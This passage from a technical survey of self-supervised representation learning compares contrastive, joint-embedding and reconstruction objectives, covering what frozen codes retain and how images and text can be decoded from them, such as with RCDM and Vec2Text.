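Many contrastive methods train on pairs of altered copies, or augmentations, of the same photograph. If each copy gets a random tint, the tint of one can't be predicted from the tint of the other, so recording it doesn't help the model match them. If the loss compares the two codes directly, recording the tint raises the loss because it makes the codes differ. The encoder scores best when it gives a green lawn and a brown one the same code. Random cropping and mirroring similarly discourage the encoder from recording position and orientation.

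*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) uses "content" for what the copies share and "style" for what differs between them. To explain why style disappears, it presents a VAE-like model for groups of related images. One term in the model's loss pulls the codes of related images towards a common point. The reconstruction term works against this pull, because the decoder can redraw each image correctly only if its code differs from the others. Contrastive losses and several related ones have the same pull but no reconstruction term. They have other ways of keeping different photographs apart, but these do little to separate two copies of the same photograph.

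To check this prediction, Bizeul and colleagues decoded images of handwritten digits and clothes from their codes. The images from VAE codes kept the original's orientation. The images lost it when the codes came from SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, or VICReg, which prevents collapse without negatives. A poor decoder could also cause this loss, but the group's other results suggest that the codes themselves lose style information. Their own model, which keeps the reconstruction term, did better than these methods on tasks that require such information, with a gain of 14.8 per cent on a set of face photographs.

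This pressure acts where the loss compares codes. CPC's matrix W can give no weight to some dimensions of a code, and a projector can remove information about tint that is still in the backbone's output, so we have to measure how much the backbone keeps. But information that never reaches the encoder is certainly lost. The image version of CPC converts photographs to greyscale before encoding them, so its codes cannot distinguish a green lawn from a brown one of equal brightness.

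Whether an alteration removes something useful depends on the later task. A dog's position in a photo is needed to outline the dog but not to identify it as a dog. The I-JEPA paper makes this objection to hand-picked alterations and adds that those designed for images do not carry over easily to other data such as sound. I-JEPA uses none, and the paper reports that it does better than methods based on altered copies at counting objects and estimating depth. Its codes are still selective, because its loss rewards only what the visible part of an image helps to predict.

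### Why slow features survive

Audio changes little from one millisecond to the next, so a model can predict the very near future from this smoothness alone. To predict further ahead, it has to rely on properties that last longer, such as the speaker's voice or the current phone, which van den Oord and colleagues call slow features. When they trained CPC to predict only two steps ahead, or 20 milliseconds, a linear probe classified 28.5 per cent of phones correctly, hardly more than the 27.6 per cent for an untrained network. Accuracy rose to 57.6 per cent with four steps and 64.6 per cent with twelve, then fell slightly to 63.8 per cent with sixteen.

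Brief events tend to disappear from the code because they share little information with the distant future. If the dog in a video blinks, recording the blink does not help the model identify the frame ten seconds later. Giving the model more information to predict from might preserve some fast changes. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), for example, gives CPC an agent's future actions to help it predict the results of those actions more accurately.

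A joint-embedding model can miss something that matters for control even when its predictor is given the actions. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained models on videos of three dots, one of which stayed still while another moved according to known actions. Although the predictor received these actions, JEPAs trained with SimCLR's or VICReg's loss recorded only the stationary dot. A model trained by reconstruction recorded both the stationary dot and the one that the actions controlled. The paper hypothesizes that the JEPAs record the stationary dot because it is the slowest feature, and ignore the rest. The stationary dot's position is enough to tell one video from another, whereas a pixel loss penalizes every dot drawn in the wrong place. This is a toy example with a small encoder.

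Besides slow features, a JEPA can keep unpredictable ones that help to predict others. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, gives the example of a traffic light that changes unpredictably. The colour of the light helps to predict whether the cars will stop, so a JEPA can lower its total error by recording it. If only each feature's own predictability mattered, the model would drop the light. Recording a brief flash that affects nothing else would not lower the error in this way. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features did become better represented when they helped to predict others.

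In the conceptual preprint *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that a code should keep what its purpose requires and discard what interferes. By this standard, a model that predicts where the dog will run can lose the blink without being defective. Kim adds that a code good enough for prediction may still lack distinctions an agent needs to choose its actions. Someone inspecting the code faces a similar problem, because they may ask about a detail that didn't help with the training task.

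### The same information can be easy or hard to use

Contrastive training often produces codes that work well with linear probes. The bound suggests that maximising mutual information explains this success. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested that explanation with invertible encoders, which lose no information because each code belongs to exactly one input. They cut MNIST digits in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves, with losses such as InfoNCE that rewarded the pair for matching codes. Smooth invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, so training could not change its true value.

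Training with this loss rearranged the information into a more useful form without adding any. The estimated mutual information still rose, and a linear classifier became better at recognising the digit from the code of its top half, surpassing the roughly 85 per cent accuracy it achieved on raw pixels. Mutual information alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

Tschannen and colleagues then trained the same kind of invertible encoder to make a linear classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below the level for raw pixels, even though every code still determined its half-digit exactly. They compare this with a PNG file, which stores a picture without loss but whose compressed bits would probably be even harder for a linear classifier to use than the pixels. They conclude that information content alone is "not sufficient to guarantee a useful geometry".

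Other experiments in the study also show that the bound does not determine a code's quality. More powerful scoring functions gave tighter bounds, but simple ones sometimes led to better codes. When different network architectures reached the same value of the bound, their codes still differed in quality. The study covers only small images, so it does not show how much each ingredient contributes in large systems, but one lossless encoder with poor accuracy is enough to prove that mutual information does not determine usefulness. CPC's results fit this conclusion. Its bound assumes that negatives are sampled independently from the whole dataset, but its best phone accuracy, 65.5 per cent, came from sampling negatives from the same speaker, which breaks that assumption.

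How much information a code holds is therefore separate from how easily a readout can extract it. On CPC's speech codes, a linear probe reached 64.6 per cent phone accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5 per cent, so the linear probe missed some of the information.

Tschannen and colleagues also trained encoders that started out invertible but didn't have to stay that way. As the estimated mutual information and the accuracy of a linear classifier on the codes rose, the encoders became harder to invert, because they shrank some differences between inputs far more than others. Such an encoder might give a green lawn and a brown lawn codes that differ only in the sixth decimal place. The colour is still in the code, but an ordinary decoder would probably draw both lawns the same.

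## How much performance is gained by dropping reconstruction

Encoders trained by reconstruction usually score lower on linear-probe tests than reconstruction-free ones. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2025) reports linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for four frozen encoders.

| Encoder | How it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE, a VAE used in many image generators | reconstructing images | 8.0% |
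| MAE-B, a masked autoencoder | reconstructing hidden patches | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | matching images with text | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-B, a successor of DINO | matching a teacher network's output | 84.5% |

These encoders differ in much more than their objectives. SD-VAE compresses a 256 by 256 photograph to 4,096 numbers, while the other three output 196,608, as many as the photograph contains. SigLIP2 learned from text that often names the object in the picture. The original masked autoencoder was trained on ImageNet alone, whereas DINOv2 was also trained on a large collection of web images. According to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li et al., 2025), DINOv2's developers selected many of those images for their similarity to the photographs in standard benchmarks.

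The widest gap in the table, 60 points, is between SD-VAE and MAE-B. Both learn by reconstruction, so reconstruction alone can't explain SD-VAE's accuracy of 8 per cent. DINOv2-B scores 16.5 points higher than MAE-B, and its extra training data probably account for some of that difference.

### Why pixel error favours the wrong details

Squared pixel error counts every pixel equally, so large areas dominate it. Suppose a code has room for one more fact about the dog photograph. Leaving out the lawn's brightness, which is 0.3 above average across 30,000 pixel values, would raise the loss by 2,700, while leaving out the outline of the ear, which changes 200 values by the same amount, would raise it by 18. Training will favour encoding the lawn's brightness, although the ear is much better evidence that the animal is a dog.

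Balestriero and LeCun argue that this happens with natural images in general. They rank the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them, as principal component analysis does, and show that deep autoencoders learn the top-ranked directions first.

To find out where the information about classes lies, they took TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, and removed some of the directions from every image before training a classifier. With only the top directions, which together explain 90 per cent of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45 per cent accuracy on test images. With only the bottom directions, which explain 20 per cent of the variance, it reached 55 per cent. (The two sets overlap a little, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100.)

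This test did not use an autoencoder, so it shows where the class information is, not what a particular code contains. The 45 per cent also shows that the high-variance directions are far from useless, despite the word "uninformative" in the paper's title. The result depends on the images. In datasets without backgrounds, the directions needed for reconstruction and classification largely overlap, even when the code is only a fifth as long as the input. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all reduce this overlap.

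The low-variance directions also take much longer to learn, because they contribute little to the error. An autoencoder's reconstructions can look good long before its code is useful for recognising objects. This may be why the masked autoencoder's accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

A further experiment shows that a large enough code can support both good reconstruction and accurate classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had to predict the class from its code. The extra task had no visible effect on the reconstruction error, but at the same error, classification accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. The pixel loss barely favours codes that are useful for classification over others that reconstruct equally well, so in this experiment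 the labels provided the missing training signal.

Masking can provide part of this gain without labels. Balestriero and LeCun report that it raises the ImageNet accuracy of masked autoencoders from about 50 per cent to 74 per cent. In their linear analysis, the benefit depends on the shape of the mask and on the dataset. For handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already rely on similar features, masking anything larger than single pixels lowers performance. They also prove that adding the same amount of Gaussian noise to every pixel makes no difference.

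### When each objective finds the useful directions

Reconstruction's preference for high variance would do no damage if the irrelevant parts of an image were faint. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) works out how faint they have to be when the encoders and decoders are linear. The data vary along k useful directions and some irrelevant ones. The code has exactly k dimensions, so an ideal encoder would keep all the useful directions and nothing else.

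Both methods train on altered copies of the inputs, made here by adding random noise. The reconstruction model has to recover the original input from a noisy copy. The joint-embedding model has to match the codes of two noisy copies of the same input. To prevent collapse, its code dimensions must be uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

Suppose the data have variance v along some direction and the alterations add noise of variance a. Each method then ranks the directions by a score and keeps the k highest. The published solutions reduce to these scores:

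joint embedding: v / (v + a)

reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the share of the variation that comes from the data rather than the alterations. The size of a direction doesn't matter in itself, because the model rescales every dimension of the code to the same variance. The reconstruction score is the same share multiplied by v, since a direction with more variance contributes more to the error. This also accounts for the result about Gaussian noise, because when a is the same for every direction, ranking by v² / (v + a) gives the same order as ranking by v.

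In the following example the code has one dimension and the dog's shape is the only useful direction.

| Direction | v | a | Joint-embedding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog's shape | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| the lawn's colour | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 66.7 |
| a faint camera flaw | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If the only irrelevant direction is the lawn, joint embedding keeps the dog and reconstruction keeps the lawn. Reconstruction would drop the lawn only if the alterations added noise of variance at least 3,025 to its colour, whereas 25 is enough for joint embedding. If the only irrelevant direction is the camera flaw, reconstruction keeps the dog, but joint embedding keeps the flaw because no alteration disturbs it.

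The general condition compares the variances of the irrelevant directions with a threshold, η²/δ, where η² is the lowest reconstruction score among the useful directions and δ is the lowest joint-embedding score among them. In the example, the threshold is 3.2/0.8 = 4, which is the variance of the dog's shape. If every irrelevant direction has a variance below the threshold, reconstruction works with alterations that target the irrelevant directions less closely than joint embedding needs. If every irrelevant variance is above it, the reverse holds. If some are above and others below, the condition doesn't determine which method needs more closely targeted alterations.

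These results hold in the limit of unlimited data, so more photographs don't help either method overcome badly chosen alterations. A supervised model with enough data can overcome them, because its training data pairs the same label with many different backgrounds.

Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding for most real data, where irrelevant features such as backgrounds tend to be strong. They tested this with deep networks by corrupting ImageNet photographs. With mild pixelation, linear probes reached 68.7 per cent for DINO and 64.9 for a masked autoencoder. With severe pixelation they reached 60.2 and 46.8, so DINO's lead grew from 4 points to 13. Blur and random noise had similar effects. These results support the theory's claim that joint embedding does better when irrelevant features are strong. The evidence that reconstruction does better when irrelevant features are weak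 comes from linear models on small datasets such as MNIST.

### Is the reconstruction loss to blame?

*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic version of JEPA, argues without such conditions that a model that reconstructs pixels has to use capacity on highly variable distractors, whether or not they matter for the task. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) examined this claim in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, using a similar artificial system for which they knew the right answer.

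The system has a hidden state of four numbers that oscillate over time. Four other numbers form a distractor, which varies independently of the state. At each step, a model receives 20 numbers, each a mixture of state, distractor and a little noise, and turns them into a code of four numbers. Potapov and colleagues measured how much of the state's variance a linear probe on the code could explain, and repeated this with increasingly strong distractors.

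In the first comparison, the VAE's score fell to about zero as the distractor grew, while JEPA's stayed high. But JEPA had to predict the code of the next time step, and the VAE had no prediction task. Potapov and colleagues therefore gave the VAE a predictor and had it also reconstruct the next observation. Its score then stayed at 10 to 20 per cent instead of falling to zero.

They then removed the reconstruction loss, which left the encoder untrained, as a random projection from 20 numbers to four. Its code still beat both VAEs, so training on reconstruction had made the code worse than no training. When they trained the encoder and the predictor in turn on prediction alone, the result came close to JEPA's.

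Principal component analysis, itself a linear autoencoder, showed that the damage came from the pixel reconstruction loss and a short code together, rather than from the loss alone. Its first four components did about as badly as the VAE's code, but under a strong distractor, components five to eight did better than JEPA. The state was still present in directions that had become weaker than the distractor, and a code of four numbers left those directions out. The theory by Van Assel and colleagues likewise gives the code exactly as many dimensions as there are useful directions, so the same explanation applies there.

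A longer code would hold both the state and the distractor, but the model would still have to tell them apart. Potapov and colleagues built an autoencoder that reconstructs from its whole code and learns a gate that passes the four most predictable features to a predictor. This model matched or beat JEPA at nearly all distractor strengths. It had trouble when the distractor was switched off, because a feature that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

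The gated model has a decoder and still finds the state, so in this system there is no trade-off between the two. How far this carries over to photographs is unknown, because everything here is linear and scores varied a good deal between runs. The gate was also set in advance to choose the correct number of features, four, and nobody knows the correct number for natural images.

### Where the gain is large, small or reversed

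Heart ultrasound shows one of the largest gains in a controlled comparison. *EchoJEPA* (2026) compares two video encoders with the same architecture, training videos (525,000 of them), augmentations and computing budget. One learned to predict codes and the other to predict pixels. The code-predicting encoder did 26.7 per cent better at estimating how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and 45.1 per cent better at recognising which view a scan shows. Van Assel and colleagues would expect joint embedding to do better on this sort of data, because ultrasound images are full of speckle that is irrelevant to both tasks.

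With ordinary photographs, whether dropping reconstruction helps or hurts can depend on which patches the training hides. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained the same small encoder to predict either codes or pixels, using the same 100 ImageNet classes and the same masks. They had to adjust the optimiser settings for the pixel version. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, averaged over two runs.

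| What the mask hides | Pixel target | Code target (I-JEPA) |
|---|---|---|
| random single patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| strips one patch high | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| one block | 58.3% | 62.9% |

Predicting codes instead of pixels gains 5.5 points when each method uses its best mask, but loses 10 to 14 points with scattered masks. Xie and Alanwar attribute the loss to a shortcut, since a model can fill in a small hole by blending the patches around it without recognising anything. Pixel targets stay the same during training, but a JEPA produces its own. An encoder that relies on blending will therefore also produce targets that blending can predict, which reinforces the shortcut.

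To test this, they replaced the moving target encoder with a trained one whose weights stayed fixed. Random patches then gave 67.3 per cent and four blocks gave 68.8. The difference was 1.5 points, compared with 19 for a moving target on the same type of hardware. These are the highest scores in the study, though the fixed encoder had already learned from block masks. The study covers one small architecture and one image dataset, so the 5.5 points should not be taken as a general figure.

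Fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further with labels instead of freezing it, closes much of the gap on ImageNet. Balestriero and LeCun report that masked autoencoders reach about 70 per cent accuracy when frozen and 84 per cent after fine-tuning. The largest model that He and colleagues fine-tuned reached 87.8 per cent, which in 2021 was the best result for any method that used only ImageNet data. So reconstruction gives the network good starting weights, even if a linear probe cannot make full use of its frozen code. Fine-tuning has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the decoder, because it changes the codes and the decoder was trained on the old ones.

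Some of the masked autoencoder's weakness also came from its design. Yang and colleagues found that in a 32-block encoder the most useful features appeared around block 20. They suspect that the small decoder was too weak, so the encoder's last blocks had to do part of the reconstruction. In one experiment they classified each ImageNet photograph by the labels of the photographs with the most similar codes. Deepening the decoder from 8 blocks to 32 raised accuracy from 35.3 to 55.8 per cent. Masking larger areas helped about as much. An even larger decoder gave poor results, perhaps because the encoder can then leave too much of the reconstruction to the decoder, as happens in VAEs with strong decoders.

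With these changes and two billion web images, the masked autoencoder Pixio beat DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, at several tasks that depend on spatial detail. Using a linear readout from frozen codes, it estimated distances in indoor photographs with a typical error of 0.37 metres, against 0.56 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 model. It was also better at reconstructing 3D scenes from two views and at a set of robot control tasks. The two were about equal at dividing an image into labelled regions. Pixio was behind in linear probing on ImageNet, but the gap shrank considerably when the last block of each model was fine-tuned. ImageNet photographs made up a tenth of DINOv3's training data but were deliberately excluded from Pixio's, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective either.

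In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained masked autoencoders and DINOv2 models on the same two billion images, at sizes from one to five billion weights. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model and tested it with questions about pictures. The DINOv2 models did better on general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, and questions about spatial relations and other visual details. The masked autoencoders did better at every size on questions that require reading text or charts. An encoder that learns by matching crops gains little from recording letters, because two crops of the same page may have no words in common, whereas every letter that a masked autoencoder gets wrong adds to its pixel error.

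## Reading frozen representations back into images and text

A researcher can work backwards from a code to an input without changing the encoder. For images, the three main ways are to search for an input with the same code, to train a decoder that returns one image per code, and to train a generator that produces many.

A toy encoder for two-pixel images illustrates the differences. It outputs only the mean of the pixels, so the input (0.2, 0.6) has the code 0.4. The inputs (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) have the same code, and the methods differ in which of these images they return.

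### Searching for an input with the same code

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the encoder's output is close to a given code z. The search minimises

‖f(x) − z‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the code of the image x is from z. The second is an image prior, a penalty on unnatural-looking pictures, weighted by λ. The main prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, every input with a mean of 0.4 matches the code perfectly. The penalty is smallest for (0.4, 0.4), the smoothest of these inputs, so the smoothness of the result comes from the prior and not from the code.

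Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the search to a close copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight main layers. AlexNet learned from labels, but its loss has no reconstruction term either. The search produced nearly photographic copies of the original from the codes of the first five layers, which are convolutional, though the copies grew fuzzier with depth. The last layer outputs only 1,000 numbers, and the search turned these into recognisable parts of the original in new arrangements. A flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes in different places. Repeating the search gives several images with nearly the same code, and the differences between them show what information the code leaves out.

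The results depend heavily on the strength of the prior. For the last layer, the average mismatch was 8.5 per cent of the typical distance between the codes of two photographs. With a prior 100 times weaker, it fell to 5.3 per cent. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that weakening the prior considerably gives images with "barely any resemblance to a natural image", so they chose its weight partly by looking at the results. An image with almost exactly the right code can look nothing like the original, and the prior largely determines which of the matching images the researcher sees.

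### Training a decoder for a frozen encoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a post-hoc decoder to predict the original photograph from its code, minimizing squared error. As with an autoencoder's decoder, the best output is the average of the images that share the code. If half the photographs with the code 0.4 have pixel values (0.2, 0.6) and the other half have (0.6, 0.2), the decoder should output (0.4, 0.4). Blur therefore suggests that the code is missing detail. Training takes a long time, but afterwards reconstructing a picture takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds to search for an image that matches the code.

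On AlexNet, the search produced sharper pictures than the decoder, but its pictures from the deepest layers lost the original's colours and the positions of its objects. The decoder recovered the colours and rough positions even from the probabilities that AlexNet assigned to the 1,000 classes. It did so on photographs it had not trained on, so the code must contain at least some of this information. The search can miss it, probably because a change of colour alters the deep code only slightly, so an image with the wrong colours matches almost as well as one with the right colours. A decoder can learn from many examples to infer the colours from these slight differences.

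To estimate how much information AlexNet's training objective discarded, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the encoder along with the decoder, making the pair an autoencoder with the same architecture. Reconstructions from the deeper layers became much more accurate, and even those from the fifth layer were almost perfect. Their estimate is the difference in reconstruction error between the frozen and trained encoders. It probably overstates the loss, because it also counts detail that the frozen code retains but the decoder can't recover.

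A decoder can also add details that the representation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on several older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale photographs. These descriptions contain no colour, yet the decoders often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly. They left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Changing the lawn's colour in the input, as in the test for an autoencoder's decoder, would expose such guesses.

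The blur makes details hard to see. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox addressed this by training a decoder to produce more natural-looking pictures. Their decoder still returns only one picture per code, and a viewer can't tell from a single sharp picture which details are uncertain.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, suggest that learned inversion did not spread to newer vision models partly because each layer needed its own large decoder. They instead trained a small inverse for each stage of the encoder and ran these inverses in sequence. They compared ViT, an image classifier, with DETR, which locates and names the objects in a picture. ViT's codes kept fine detail and colour throughout. DETR's reconstructions lost detail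 with depth, and the colours of a recoloured scene drifted towards typical ones. DETR may replace unusual colours with typical ones, but an inverse trained on squared error would also output typical colours if the code contained no colour information.

Their results also show that pixel error can be a poor measure of what a code contains. Reconstructions from DETR's later stages had a higher average error than the dataset's mean image, a plain greyish picture, but a viewer could still make out structured objects in the reconstructions.

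### Sampling many pictures from one code

Bordes and colleagues train their Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM), a network, to predict the noise added to a photograph from the noisy picture and the photograph's code. To draw a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the code. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same code. For the toy encoder, the network would draw (0.2, 0.6) about half the time and (0.6, 0.2) the other half, instead of their average.

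Bordes and colleagues infer that features that stay the same across samples are in the code and features that vary are not. With the toy encoder, the order of the two pixels varies, and the code doesn't contain it, as the rule predicts. But the rule fails for the difference between the pixels, which is 0.4 in every sample even though the code doesn't contain it. The generator learned that difference from the training photographs, and would produce the same pairs for the input (0.4, 0.4).

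The part of the rule about varying features depends on whether the samples have the code that guided them. To test this, Bordes and colleagues encoded each sample again and ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by how close their codes were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was the closest. All the encoders were versions of ResNet-50, and each had its own RCDM. They included SwAV, which trains by matching the clusters assigned to altered copies of an image, and Barlow Twins, which penalises redundancy between the dimensions of the code.

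| Encoder | Mean rank of the original photograph |
|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 |
| SwAV | 1.01 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 |
| ResNet-50 trained on labels | 5.65 |

Bordes and colleagues attribute the supervised network's higher figure to its training, which gives photographs of the same class similar codes. A small error in a sample's code is then enough to put it closer to another photograph of that class than to the original. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the generator ignored the supervised code.

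Two codes can differ even when the rank is 1. The codes for green-lawn and brown-lawn versions of one photograph, for example, may be much closer to each other than to the code for any other photograph. The original could then rank first for every sample, whatever the colour of the lawn, even though the code records that colour in small differences. Variation across samples therefore shows only that a feature has little effect on the code, which may still record it.

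### What backbones keep and projectors lose

Bordes and colleagues tested the part of the rule about constant features by altering a test photograph, for example by turning it grey, and checking whether the samples changed with it. They used this test to compare backbones with projectors. The backbones of DINO and SimCLR kept information about the object's size, the background colours, and whether the picture was in colour, even though the projectors had been trained to give differently cropped and coloured copies of an image the same code. Only vertical shifts had no visible effect on the samples. Bordes and colleagues call it "mistaken" to believe that these backbones are invariant to the alterations used in training.

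Projectors lost much more information than backbones. Images sampled from their codes varied widely, and some showed a different kind of object from the original. DINO's projector discarded the background's colours and the distinction between grey and colour, but kept the object's size. SimCLR's kept some information about the background. Barlow Twins was an exception. Samples from its projector, which outputs 8,192 numbers, looked much like those from its backbone, but followed changes in colour less closely.

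In all four methods that Bordes and colleagues tested, linear probes on ImageNet were 8 to 10 points more accurate on the backbone than on the projector. Accuracy was between 69 and 75 per cent for backbones and between 61 and 65 per cent for projectors. Bordes and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that projectors lose. This explanation fits Barlow Twins less well, because its accuracy fell from 72.6 to 62.9 per cent although its samples hardly changed. Its projector may have kept most of the information but arranged it in a way that is harder for a linear classifier to use. Tschannen and colleagues found that this can happen even when an encoder loses no information.

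The comparison of backbones and projectors rests mostly on looking at samples generated from a few photographs. Bordes and colleagues did not measure how much colour or size varied across a large test set, so their evidence is too weak to establish small differences, though it can show large ones. It is enough to reject the idea that a reconstruction-free loss erases from the backbone everything the loss treats as irrelevant. Background and style varied more in samples from a ResNet-50 trained on labels than in samples from the self-supervised backbones. The lack of a reconstruction loss therefore does not by itself determine how much of a photograph a backbone keeps.

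RCDM can also help explain a failure that a probe only detects. Bordes and colleagues trained a VICReg encoder on crops alone, without the usual colour changes. A linear probe on its codes reached 95 per cent accuracy on the training photographs but only about 20 per cent on new ones. When they used RCDM to generate pictures from the code of a guitar photograph, the colours matched the original but the guitar's shape was lost. The encoder had apparently learned to match crops by colour and texture, which was enough for its training task.

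Ordinary VICReg training goes through a similar stage. After one pass through the data, images generated from a parrot's code showed vehicles in the parrot's colours. By the fifth pass, the shapes were much clearer.

Poor samples can come from a limitation of the generator rather than from information lost by the encoder. An RCDM trained on ImageNet was bad at reproducing the coloured maps that mark objects in street scenes, which look very different from photographs. Bordes and colleagues then trained a new generator on such maps, using codes from the same frozen DINO encoder, and its samples nearly matched the originals. Although the encoder had never trained on these maps either, its codes contained enough information to redraw them, which the first generator had not learned to do.

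### Editing a code and viewing the result

Once an encoder has a post-hoc decoder, a researcher can change the code and see how the decoded image changes, much as in the latent traversals of a VAE. Bordes and colleagues started with the SimCLR code of a dog wearing clothes and looked up the photographs with the most similar codes. They then set the dimensions that were most often active across this group to zero. The decoder generated various clothes without a dog, probably because most of the similar photographs showed dogs without clothes. When they instead replaced the values of these dimensions with those from another dog's code, the decoder generated that dog wearing clothes.

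This worked better with self-supervised encoders than with the supervised one. The results suggest that the codes store information about dogs, clothes and backgrounds partly in different dimensions, though the evidence consists of selected examples. Those examples also use large groups of dimensions, chosen separately for each photograph, so a person still could not name what a single dimension does.

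The same generators showed how small pixel changes designed to mislead a network affect a code. When a photograph of a dog was changed this way, the generators produced pictures of a lion from the supervised network's code. They still produced pictures of dogs from the self-supervised encoders' codes until the changes were large enough to see.

### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP 2

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used a post-hoc decoder to compare the training objectives of SigLIP and SigLIP 2. SigLIP uses a contrastive loss and learns only to match images with their texts. SigLIP 2 has the same architecture but adds captioning, masked prediction and self-distillation, in which the network learns from a teacher's output, as in DINO.

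For a 224 by 224 photograph, each encoder outputs a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph has, so neither encoder has to discard anything for lack of space. Allakhverdov and colleagues froze the encoders and gave each a decoder with four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. They trained the decoders on 115,000 everyday photographs to minimise squared pixel error.

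They then encoded each original and its reconstruction with a separate scoring network and measured how similar the two codes were. SigLIP 2's reconstructions scored higher at all four resolutions (224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels per side). The p-values were all about 0.0002 or lower, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the difference. Reconstructions also improved at higher resolutions.

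Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks makes an encoder retain more of the image than contrastive training does. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion because the two encoders also trained on different data, English text for SigLIP and many languages for SigLIP 2. Even if the added objectives explain the whole difference, the experiment changed three of them at once, so the results can't show which one helped.

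None of the added objectives requires the encoder to reproduce pixels. If they caused the improvement, an encoder can learn to keep more of an image without a reconstruction loss. This would fit Bordes and colleagues' finding that the backbone can keep a feature that the training objective leaves out.

The choice of scoring networks is another reason for caution. Allakhverdov and colleagues used SigLIP 2 itself and CLIP, an older model that also learned by matching images with texts. A reconstruction can score well with these networks if it preserves the features they encode, even if it loses others. SigLIP 2 may also give higher scores to pictures made from its own codes, though CLIP gave the same ranking. The result would be more convincing if it also held for pixel error on new photographs, or with a scoring network trained in a different way.

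Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested how SigLIP 2 represents colour. They swapped the red and blue values in 1,024 photographs and looked for one matrix Q that turned each patch's original code into its code after the swap. They required Q to preserve distances and, like the colour swap itself, to restore the original when applied twice. When they applied Q to the codes of new photographs and decoded the results, the pictures looked almost the same as reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped before encoding.

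The same decoder produced both sets of pictures, so its biases should affect both in roughly the same way, and the result is good evidence that the code represents colour in a regular, nearly linear form. Q leaves some directions in the code almost unchanged and reverses others. These directions may not line up with the code's dimensions, so inspecting its 768 numbers one by one could miss them. A researcher who already knows which change to look for can find them with a thousand pairs of photographs.

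Another matrix reduced the amount of blue each time Allakhverdov and colleagues applied it. A third changed the codes of greyscale photographs so that they decoded as colour pictures. It worked well for skin, grass and sky, whose colours are predictable. The matrix supplied typical colours that were not in the greyscale photographs, so its success shows that the code relates kinds of objects to their usual colours. It does not show that the code kept the original colours.

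### Recovering a text from its embedding

Search engines and databases often store a text embedding, a single code for a whole passage, to find passages with similar meanings. According to *ctELM* (2026), a study of decoding clinical trial embeddings, such codes became practical through contrastive learning on pooled codes of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A contrastive loss only requires related passages to have similar codes, so the codes might not preserve the exact wording.

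Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that the exact wording of a short passage can often be recovered from its embedding. Their method, Vec2Text, combines a trained decoder with a search. A language model first guesses the text from its embedding. If the original is "the dog slept on the lawn", the guess might be "a dog lies on the grass". The frozen encoder then embeds the guess. A second language model uses the guess, its embedding, the original's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to propose a corrected text. These last two steps repeat with each corrected text. The strongest version uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the original's.

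Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on GTR, an openly available encoder, and on OpenAI's ada-002. The table gives the share of passages that Vec2Text recovered word for word.

| Encoder and passage length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, up to 128 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

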